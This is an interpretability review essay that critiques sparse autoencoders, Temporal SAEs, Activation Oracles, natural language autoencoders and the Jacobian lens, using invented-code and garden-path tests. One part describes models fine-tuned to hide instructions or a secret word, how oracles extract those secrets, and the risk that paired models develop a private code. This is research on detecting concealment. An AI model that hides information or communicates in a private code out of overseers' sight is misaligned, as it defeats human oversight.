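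Even if the three bracket features in the table above followed their explanations perfectly, they would give the same readings for "((()))" and "(()())", which have different structures. In the first string, each pair sits inside the previous one, while in the second, an outer pair holds two separate pairs. The readings would match because neither string reaches a depth of 11 or contains brackets of the second type, and in both the outermost pair closes only at the end. Menon and colleagues also found features whose value at an opening bracket determines the value at its partner, which is closer to a parse. But these features take only a few distinct values, so many pairs must share the same value.

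The probe in the garden-path study comes closer because it predicts a relation between two words. Its designers built it as part of a full parser, which combines many such predictions into a tree. Hanna and Mueller used it for a single prediction per sentence, the relation between the verb and the final noun. Like the probe for the letter cipher, it learned from labeled examples, so it provides little evidence about what an SAE would find.

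*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) checks SAE features against pairings of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. For a simple sentence, a full set of these pairings would specify who did what to whom. Top-$k$ SAEs matched the pairings less well than SAEs trained with the pairings as labels, which the paper describes as expected, since ordinary SAEs have no information about which pairings the researchers want. The score measures how reliably a feature is more active when a pairing is present than when it is absent. This is again a measure of correlation, so the result extends Menon and colleagues' correlational finding but does not test their finding about causal effects.

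Part of the difficulty may be that a standard SAE treats tokens separately, while a parse relates them to one another. *Priors in Time* (2025) uses garden-path sentences to test a method that takes earlier text into account.

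## Feature extraction that takes earlier text into account

*Priors in Time* argues that standard SAEs miss much of the structure that connects tokens, and proposes a version with an attention layer that also reads the activations at earlier tokens. This method gives more orderly pictures of stories, garden-path sentences and word maps. But the attention layer could create some of that order, and the researchers did little to test whether the model uses what the method finds.

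### Why a standard SAE treats tokens as independent

For a text of $T$ tokens with activations $h_1,\dots,h_T$, SAE training adds up the same two terms for every token:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t\rVert_1$$

Minimizing this sum is equivalent to looking for the most probable feature values, given the activations:

1. By Bayes' rule, $P(z\mid h)$ is proportional to $P(h\mid z)\,P(z)$. The most probable $z$ therefore minimizes $-\log P(h\mid z)-\log P(z)$.
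2. If the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve, $-\log P(h\mid z)$ is the squared error, apart from constants.
3. The sparsity term then has to be $-\log P(z)$, which expresses what the SAE assumes about the features before it sees any activation. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum over tokens into a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1}$$

A distribution made of identical factors, one per token, assumes that tokens are independent and that each position has the same distribution. Top-$k$ SAEs have no penalty term, but they amount to drawing a new set of $k$ features at every token, with all sets equally likely. Under these assumptions, ten sentences about a boat don't make a boat feature any more likely at the next word, and the 500th token needs about as many features as the fifth.

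An SAE's outputs can still look related across tokens. If 50 activations in a row contain the direction for boats, the SAE's boat feature can activate on all 50. But the training doesn't favor a consistent description over one that changes from token to token.

The preprint of *Priors in Time* proves that such changes are sometimes unavoidable. If the activations around some point vary in more directions than the number of features the SAE may use at once, no single set of features can reconstruct them all, so the SAE must use different sets for nearby activations. For example, an SAE limited to one feature at a time would have to keep switching features to reconstruct activations that lie on a circle, and someone inspecting the features one by one might never notice the circle.

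### Evidence that activations depend on earlier text

The researchers made three measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using texts from the Pile, a large public collection.

The first estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. The researchers took the activations at position $t$ in many different texts, scaled them to length one, and compared every pair:

$$\text{dimension}(t)=\frac{1}{\text{average of }\cos^2\!\big(h_t^{(i)},h_t^{(j)}\big)\text{ over all pairs }i\neq j}$$

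The estimate is about $d$ for vectors that point in random directions in a $d$-dimensional space. For the activations, it rose steadily along the text, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later activations need more features.

The formula measures variety across texts, not the contents of any one activation, so that conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn from 10 possibilities early in a text and from 100 later, and each concept had its own perpendicular direction. The estimate would rise from 10 to 100, even though one feature would always be enough to describe each activation.

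Next, the researchers measured how similar each activation is to those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity depended on where the tokens were in the text as well as on the distance between them, which means that the activations' statistics change along the text.

Finally, the researchers tested how much of an activation they could rebuild by combining earlier ones. Up to 500 earlier activations accounted for as much as 80% of the variance, while 500 random directions would account for only about 12% in Llama, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. But the researchers chose the best combination after seeing the current activation, so the 80% doesn't measure how well earlier activations could have predicted it.

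These results are good evidence that tokens are not independent, but they don't measure how much assuming independence harms an SAE. The comparisons below provide evidence on that.

### Splitting an activation in two

The preprint calls the new method Temporal Feature Analysis, and the published version calls it a Temporal SAE. It describes each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a new part, using one dictionary for both:

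$$h_t\approx Dz^{\text{pred}}_t+Dz^{\text{new}}_t$$

An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of them. The component of the current activation along that average is the predictable part. An ordinary top-$k$ encoder, or a variant called BatchTopK that fixes only the average number of active features, then describes the remainder:

$$z^{\text{new}}_t=\sigma\big(D^\top(h_t-Dz^{\text{pred}}_t)\big)$$

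Here $\sigma$ is the step that keeps only the largest entries. Training minimizes

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t-D(z^{\text{pred}}_t+z^{\text{new}}_t)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(z^{\text{new}}_t)$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Because $R$ applies only to the new part, the method assumes independence only for whatever the earlier text doesn't account for. The predictable part can use any number of dictionary entries.

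A two-dimensional example without the dictionary shows what the split does. The first number in each activation measures how much the text is about the sea, and the second depends on the current word. Two earlier tokens have activations (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the current token has (5, 3). With equal attention weights, the earlier two average to (4, 0). The component of (5, 3) in that direction is (5, 0), which is the predictable part, and the remainder, (0, 3), is new.

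Now let the next token have the activation (5, −2). The average of the three tokens before it is about (4.33, 1). The same steps give a predictable part of about (4.31, 0.99) and a new part of about (0.69, −2.99). The cosine similarities between these last two tokens are:

| Compared vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Whole activations | 0.61 |
| Predictable parts | 0.97 |
| New parts | −0.97 |

The split separated the lasting topic from the changing word, as intended. But the two predictable parts are so similar mainly because they come from averages over almost the same tokens. Any method that averages over earlier text will tend to make neighboring tokens look alike, which matters for most of the tests below.

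Calling this part "predictable" is also an overstatement. The current activation helps set the attention weights, so this part can't be computed before the current token arrives.

The researchers trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They also trained three standard SAEs on the same data (one with the usual penalty, one top-$k$, one BatchTopK), because existing SAEs had given "wildly inconsistent" results. The new method reconstructed activations about as well as the best of the three, explaining 73 to 79% of the variance.

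The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 64 to 66% for the new part. The researchers write that the predictable part's share by length agrees with the 80% they had found earlier, but the 80% was a share of variance. Because the predictable part is large but explains so little variance, it probably changes little from one token to the next, and much of it may be common to all activations.

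It is also hard to read as a list of features, because the roughly 2,000 dictionary entries that contribute to it vary together in only 20 to 30 effective dimensions. The new part looks much more like the output of an ordinary SAE, and the researchers could name its features in the usual way, such as optimism and slang.

### Stories and their events

In short children's stories, the predictable part followed a smooth path from token to token. The researchers projected the codes into three dimensions and measured how much each path wound. The predictable part scored 2.8, the raw activations 77, and the standard SAEs between 87 and 1,069.

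They also divided the activations' changes over time into a slow half and a fast half, then measured how closely each method's codes matched them, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Codes | Match with slow half | Match with fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

An average over earlier text changes slowly whatever the text is about, so it is unsurprising that the predictable part matches the slow half. The standard SAEs match the fast half better, but they also partly match the slow half.

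For a more direct test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and labeled the boundaries. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop, and the text continues as Python code. The researchers compared the codes of tokens from the same event with those of tokens from different events. In the top-$k$ and BatchTopK SAEs, the average similarity was only about 0.13 within an event and 0.02 between events. The predictable parts were much more similar within an event.

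However, tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, and averaging makes nearby tokens similar. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some with an event boundary between them and some without, and would include a running average of the activations as a baseline. In the preprint, a version trained with only the predictable part showed the events less clearly. Training the two parts together therefore seems to help, but this result doesn't establish how clearly a running average would show the events.

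### What "correctly parse" means

According to the abstract, the method can "correctly parse garden path sentences". In "The old man the boat", for example, "the old" means old people and "man" is the verb, but readers tend to take "the old man" as a noun phrase.

In the first test, the researchers built trees by calculating the cosine similarity between the codes of every two tokens and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. In the correct reading of "The old man the boat", "man" belongs with "the boat" rather than "the old". The tree built from the predictable part grouped the words this way, while the trees from the standard SAEs matched the misleading reading. The researchers show a few such trees but don't score them against a parser's output or linguists' hand-parsed sentences. Even a correct tree would show only which words belong together, not which one is the subject.

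The second test used 50 garden-path sentences written by GPT-5 and an unambiguous version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, then compared the averages. They expected the verb to be more similar to the object than to the subject. They also expected the similarity between verb and subject to be about the same in both types of sentence, reasoning that the code should hold every possible reading until the object arrives. Each cell gives the similarities for the two types, with the lower one first:

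| Codes | Verb and subject | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with penalty | 0.26, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.96 |
| Top-$k$ SAE | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05, 0.44 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| New part | −0.06, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.52 |
| Predictable part | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.85 |

The first expectation holds for every method in both types of sentence, and the standard SAEs' margins are about as wide as those of the predictable part, or wider. If a verb's resemblance to its object counts as a correct parse, the standard SAEs also parse these sentences correctly.

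The predictable part stands out because its numbers barely change between the two types, but a code that ignored grammar could be just as steady. The averages are also hard to interpret because some of the unambiguous versions change the sentence structure. In one, a comma turns "The old train the young fight" into "The old train, the young fight", where "train" has no object.

Word order might explain the similarity between verb and object. The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't reflect "the boat". The predictable part at "boat" comes from an average over earlier text, which can include "man", but no text precedes the first "The". This could make the verb resemble the words after it more than the words before it, regardless of grammar.

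"The old man saw boats" would be a useful comparison. Its first three words are the same, so they have the same codes, but "man" now belongs with "the old". If the method follows grammar, the code for "man" should be more similar to the codes for "the old" than to those for "saw boats".

Similarity between whole codes is also a poor way to show that standard SAEs fail, because a few syntactic features can strongly affect the model's output while barely changing a similarity score computed over all active features. Hanna and Mueller found such features with standard SAEs and reversed a model's preferred reading by changing them.

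### A word grid and the one causal test

The preprint also includes a test, absent from the published version, of structure that only the prompt provides. Following Park and colleagues, the researchers placed nine words on a 3-by-3 grid and gave Gemma 2 2B random walks of 500 words across it. In PCA plots, the grid was clear in the predictable part but only partly visible in the standard SAEs and the new part.

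Arditi showed that mixing the vectors of neighboring words is enough to produce such a map, and the method's attention layer can mix them further. So the clearer grid may come partly from the method rather than the model.

The researchers then used the main directions in the PCA plot to change the representation at the last word of a walk to that of another word. If the edit worked, the model should predict the other word's neighbors. Editing the predictable part worked for four of the nine words, while editing with the standard SAEs worked for essentially none. According to the text, no other representation allowed such edits, but in an appendix, two of the four words also responded to edits of the new part.

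This is some evidence that the model uses information in the predictable part, but not that it uses the grid. The edit may only change the current word, and a model that copies would then give the new word's neighbors.

### What the method can work out for itself

The researchers report no causal tests other than these edits, and they acknowledge that stronger claims will need larger interventions. Training limits how much the method can add that isn't in the current activation, since the predictable part has to help reconstruct that activation. But most of the comparisons above used the codes rather than the reconstructed vectors, and a code can contain details from earlier tokens that have little effect on the reconstruction.

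With an invented key, the method itself could do the decoding. In the prompt "dax red wug blue fep green wug", the method's attention layer could act as an induction head and copy information about "blue" to the final "wug". Someone who found "blue" in the predictable part would then have recovered the plaintext, even if the model had not yet retrieved it at that layer. It is unclear whether an attention layer trained on ordinary text would do this, but a standard SAE can't, because its only input is the activation at "wug".

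The training results are another reason for caution. In some runs on Llama, the new part suddenly took over and left the predictable part useless, until the researchers switched from top-$k$ to BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part made up only about 40% of the code by length. The researchers think this result is real, because layers near the output may discard context that is no longer needed. The failed runs are harder to reconcile with the idea that the split reveals a division the model itself makes.

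Two experiments would help to separate the method's contribution from the model's:

- **Random weights.** Researchers could train the method on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with standard SAEs. If the predictable part still divided stories into events, the model's learned representations could not be the reason.
- **Swapped parts.** They could exchange only the rebuilt predictable parts at the final "wug" between two prompts with different keys, and see whether the answers change places.

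### New combinations of known features

An invented code is also difficult for an SAE because it combines features that rarely occur together, such as those for "apple" and "school". An SAE's encoder is a fixed function that learned from the combinations in its training data. The alternative is to search for the best features separately for each activation, by solving

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

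with repeated small corrections. The difference in how well the two approaches recover the true features is the amortization gap. ("Amortized" means that the encoder does the expensive work once, in training.)

The gap between a simple encoder and a separate search arises because a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, so the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose the features are $a=(1,0,0)$, $b=(0,1,0)$ and $c\approx(0.6,0.6,0.53)$, and the activation is $a+b=(1,1,0)$. A simple encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 1.2 for $c$. If it can keep only two features, it keeps $c$ and loses $a$ or $b$. A separate search finds that $a+b$ fits exactly, while any pair that uses $c$ leaves an error in the third coordinate. Training can teach an encoder to correct for overlaps in familiar combinations,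 but those corrections may fail on new ones.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In the training data, the first feature occurred with the second and the second with the third, while the test data combined the first with the third. SAEs did badly on such new combinations regardless of the amount of training data, the number of features or the sparsity. A separate search for each input recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary.

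Yet the search did not close the gap when it had to use the SAE's own dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions were often substantially wrong. An older dictionary-learning method did better on small problems but also failed when there were many features.

The approach had some success on real activations. On a benchmark that uses features to classify texts, a separate search with a learned dictionary outperformed top-$k$ SAEs on all eight Gemma 2 2B datasets. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method without labels to beat a probe on the raw activations. These tests didn't involve an invented code. The results suggest that a better search might find the plaintext feature at a code word, but only if the model has activated that feature and the dictionary's direction for it is roughly correct.

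The same theory suggests that a linear probe could miss a plaintext that is present in the activation. For a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs activations of about 920 numbers to recover the concepts, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Activations in many models have around 4,000.

### One set of features for a whole turn

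In a June 2026 note, Anthropic researchers took a simpler approach to earlier text. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. This gives one short list of features per turn, whereas a standard SAE gives one per token.

The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a large set of real conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The standard SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

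Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judged the features in two ways. It identified the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the standard ones, which often reveal particular words. When asked which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. Both tests measure how well the features describe a text, not whether the model being studied uses them.

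For an arbitrary key, averaging may remove the very information that matters. Compare "dax = red, wug = blue" with "dax = blue, wug = red". If each activation is a word vector plus a tag for its pair, as Feng and Steinhardt propose, both prompts have the same total, ignoring the punctuation:

$$f(\text{dax})+f(\text{wug})+f(\text{red})+f(\text{blue})+2b(1)+2b(2)$$

Real activations probably don't add up so neatly, so the averages may still differ a little. But a turn-averaged SAE is much better suited to detecting that a conversation contains a code than to finding out what the code words mean.

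## Methods that put activations into words

Someone has to name the features an SAE finds, whether they describe a token or a whole turn. Activation Oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens produce words directly, so a researcher could apply one of them at the code word "wug" and hope to read its meaning, "blue". The closest published tests use base64 and the Caesar cipher, which models can learn in training, so they don't show that any of these methods can recover a key learned from the prompt. The oracles and autoencoders each contain a whole language model, so they may also solve the code themselves, as a Temporal SAE's attention layer might.

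### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the activations of the original, or target, model. The method works like this:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ from one layer.
2. Write a second prompt for the oracle, with $K$ placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
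3. At layer 1 of the oracle, add each saved vector to the activation $h_i$ at its placeholder, after giving the vector the same length as $h_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

4. Fine-tune the oracle to make the correct answer $a$ more probable, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal L = -\log p(a \mid \text{question}, v_1,\dots,v_K)$$

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the instructions for how a model should behave, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the other 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and must predict the words before or after it.

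The test closest to an invented code uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions without revealing them. The instructions were written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and the oracle had to state the hidden instruction. In another test, 20 models had each learned in fine-tuning to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never to say it. Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the imaginary-people test that Li and colleagues' verbalizer had failed.

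| Hidden information | Where the target model got it | Oracle | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 instruction | Coded text in the prompt | 59% | 52%, logit lens |
| Secret word | Fine-tuning | 21% | 4%, logit lens |
| Facts about imaginary people | Fine-tuning | 14% | 5%, Patchscopes |

The last row is for open models. With Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, the oracle got 35% of the facts right.

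In the base64 test, unlike the dax prompt, only the message is new, because base64 has one public key that the model could learn in training. The other two tests have no key in the prompt. They show that an oracle can sometimes read information stored in the target's weights, but a model that learns a code in context has to store or look up the pairs while it processes the prompt.

The third secret-keeping task, alongside the base64 instruction and the secret word, was guessing the user's gender. On two of the three tasks, the oracle also beat the best method without access to activations. That method, a strong form of asking the target directly, starts a sentence such as "The secret is..." and has the target finish it.

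Training on more varied data made the oracles more reliable. The full training set gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle only on questions about system prompts, its accuracy on the user's gender was 91% at the best learning rate but 65% at the second best. Results with the full set depended much less on the learning rate. Injecting the vectors one layer earlier lowered the Llama scores by 1 to 11%.

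The oracles still often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little information, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues defend the low scores on imaginary people by pointing out that the target models' own knowledge was brittle. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. That could explain some of the wrong answers, but it doesn't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one.

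### When the verbalizer solves the code itself

A verbalizer may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues call this text inversion. With the dax prompt, the verbalizer could recover the words, look up "wug" itself, and answer "blue" even if the target model had never completed the look-up.

An Activation Oracle is well prepared to do this, since 60% of its training examples reward it for working out neighboring text. Karvonen and colleagues supplied only one activation in two-thirds of their classification examples, because an oracle with activations from the whole text could often solve the task by reconstructing that text. They also rely on the tests with fine-tuned models, where reconstructing the prompt reveals nothing about the secret.

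That defense works for the secret words but not for base64. The paper says that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but anyone who recovers a base64 string can decode it. The oracle did best with activations from the whole sequence, so it may have reconstructed the coded instruction and translated it itself. The 59% therefore doesn't show how often the oracle read a translation that Llama had already made.

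Li and colleagues' comparison with plain text shows whether a verbalizer *could* solve a task from the words. To find out whether it *did*, one has to make the target's answer differ from the answer that the prompt supports. With the dax prompt, the control could go as follows:

1. Write a second prompt in which "wug" means red and "dax" means blue. Record what the induction heads add to the activation at the final equals sign.
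2. Run the first prompt again, where "wug" means blue, but replace the induction heads' output at the final equals sign with the recorded output. Check that the target now answers "red".
3. Give the verbalizer the activations from this altered run and ask what the last "wug" stands for.

The activations at the earlier words still describe a prompt in which "wug" is blue. A verbalizer that reconstructs the prompt and solves the code should therefore answer "blue", while one that reads the target's result should answer "red". The experimenter should also confirm that the verbalizer answers "blue" on the unaltered run. The swap should be confined to the heads' output, because replacing the whole final activation would bring in other information about the second prompt, which a verbalizer could use to reconstruct that prompt.

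An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target, so it might well make the same mistake as the target when solving the code from the text. This would make the results ambiguous in an easier test, which is to collect prompts on which the target makes a mistake and check whether the verbalizer gives the same wrong answer.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An Activation Oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by judging a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. Their autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer $V$ receives one activation and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor $R$, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one under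 study, reads $z$ and outputs a vector. Training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because gradients can't pass back through a discrete choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the ones that gave a smaller reconstruction error.

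Nothing in this objective requires $z$ to be readable or true. In principle, the two parts could agree on a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. They report the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

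where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. On the researchers' evaluations of three Claude models, the descriptions also became more informative during training.

Text inversion could be a very good strategy under this objective. Suppose the description quotes the dax prompt. The reconstructor starts with the target's own lower layers, so it might perform the look-up again and rebuild an activation that contains "blue". The error would be small even though the description did not state the solution. The starting summaries may encourage this, since they describe the text the model read and not what the model worked out from it. A description that says "wug means blue" would be more useful, but the objective does not directly reward it more than a quotation.

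Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, with a rhyme that the model had yet to write. Claude Opus 4.6 read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and normally continued with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, and passed both descriptions through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they changed the model's activation to

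$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be reconstructed poorly.

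The model had learned about rabbits and rhymes in training, so this is not a test of an invented code, but the same design would easily work for one. A researcher could change "wug means blue" to "wug means red" in a description and check whether the model's answer for "wug" changes while its answers for "dax" and "fep" stay the same.

The descriptions also contain false details. The one at the line break quotes "Can you fix this poem? I need some rhymes", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details usually fit the theme of the text. For instance, a description may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens, so they advise reading for recurring themes. This is sensible for a story but much less helpful for a key, because "wug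 means red" and "wug means blue" have the same theme, and a description that mentions only colors would leave the code unsolved.

### Directions that lead to words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach that needs no second language model. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over positions and texts:

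$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves vectors unchanged, this is the logit lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the average gives one direction that tends to make the model output that word at some point, in many contexts.

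The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but ten were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding known intermediate steps. Other ways of computing and averaging the Jacobian made little difference. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the readings start to make sense about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next word.

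To test whether the model uses a direction, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one word's share of an activation for another's. If $V$ holds the directions for the two words and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c=V^\dagger h$ gives the amount of each, and the new activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Afterwards it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to these two directions is the same as before. In the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

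The lens can't solve a code by text inversion, since $J_\ell$ is a fixed matrix that doesn't depend on the current prompt. But "blue" could still appear at "wug" simply because the dax prompt mentions all three colors. Mentioning a concept was often enough to bring it into the readings. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a long list of animals, the readings soon filled with animal words, including ones that came later in the list. In a convincing reading, "blue" would rank above "red" and "green" at "wug", and the order would change when the key changes.

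A complete key is even less likely to appear. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma across all layers from about a third of the way through the model to just before the output, and only one or two were present at a single layer. The lens also treats its readings as separate words, which Gurnee and colleagues list as a limitation. If it returned "dax, wug, red, blue", the output would not show which word goes with which color. Invented words that split into several tokens have no direction of their own, though a plaintext word such as "blue" usually does.

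The researchers tried to get past the single-token limit by building directions from passages that lead up to a chosen word. This recovered longer words such as "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer too early. None of the swaps in questions about small numbers worked at normal strength, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the words.

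A code could be tested in much the same way as the spider question. The prompt would state "dax = spider, wug = ant" and ask how many legs a dax has. To answer, the model would need the plaintext "spider" as an intermediate step but would not have to output it. If swapping "spider" and "ant" in the activations at the final "dax" changed the answer from 8 to 6, the model would be using a plaintext that it had learned from the prompt.

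### A Caesar cipher with the words suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues included a cipher in a broader test of what a model can still do when they suppress the directions that the lens reads. They found the ten most active directions at every token, over a range of layers, and removed the activation's component along each. They exempted any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply stopping the model from giving its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

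As a check, they first used the questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of them correctly, and heavy suppression brought its accuracy close to zero. They then ran 14 tasks:

| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | Judging grammatical acceptability, sentiment, finding the odd one out, multiple-choice knowledge, finding an answer in a passage |
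| Well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, questions with an intermediate step, translation, sonnets |
| Smaller when the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics, compared with answering the same problems directly |

The paper shows the scores for each task only in a chart. It doesn't specify whether the prompt gave the shift or the model had to find it. Either way, a Caesar cipher moves every letter by the same number of places, a procedure the model could have learned in training. The drop after the ablation suggests that decoding depends on some of the directions the lens reads. It doesn't show that any of those directions represented the plaintext, since the ablation may also have removed the shift, the idea of a cipher, or something the model needs to write any answer.

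The last possibility is worth taking seriously because the same ablation damaged sonnets and summaries. Most of the tasks it did not damage involve choosing or copying an answer, while most of those it damaged involve producing one. Answer format can't explain every result, because the ablation also badly damaged performance on questions with an intermediate step, which have very short answers. Still, a fairer comparison between grammar and ciphers would use the same format for both. The model could choose which of four words a coded word stands for, and which of four sentences is grammatical.

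The result may not carry over to the dax prompt, which a model can solve by copying. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression disrupted the prediction of ordinary text much less than questions with an intermediate step. If the induction heads can send "blue" directly to the output, the model may answer correctly without "blue" appearing in the middle layers. An empty reading there would then be accurate and would not mean that the model had failed to decode.

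The lens can also show a representation that the model doesn't use for its current task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language the prompt never named, and the language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish.

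### Grammar without its names

The model could still judge grammar with its most verbalizable directions suppressed, but this alone is limited evidence about parsing. A model can reject "The cats sleeps" by comparing two words, without working out the structure of a long sentence. The ablation also removed only ten directions at each token, and the researchers estimate that about 25 are typically active, so the others could still have carried some grammatical information.

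Their experiments on individual grammatical properties are more direct. In one, the model read the same passage twice, each time after a different question. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten words at any position in the passage. When it had to name the part of speech that would come next, "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three positions. The same happened with tense and with singular and plural. The model evidently used these properties in both cases, but their names became readable only when it had to name them.

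Gurnee and colleagues then looked for the properties outside the lens's directions. They built probes for verb tense, part of speech, capitalization and programming language, and removed the part of each probe that up to 25 lens directions could account for. They used 24 examples of each property. Text that had a property moved the corresponding probe by three to six standard deviations. Telling the model to imagine the property, such as imagining that a present-tense sentence was in the past, left the probe within about one standard deviation of its starting value but made the property's name much stronger in the lens. By contrast, a sentence that was actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

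So the lens can show "past" for a sentence in the present tense and fail to show it for one in the past tense. The researchers found a similar division among SAE features. Most had no strong connection to a small set of words, and these were largely features for syntax and other bookkeeping, such as one for section headings in academic papers. The syntactic features that reversed a model's reading of garden-path sentences may also lack such a connection, although they came from much smaller models.

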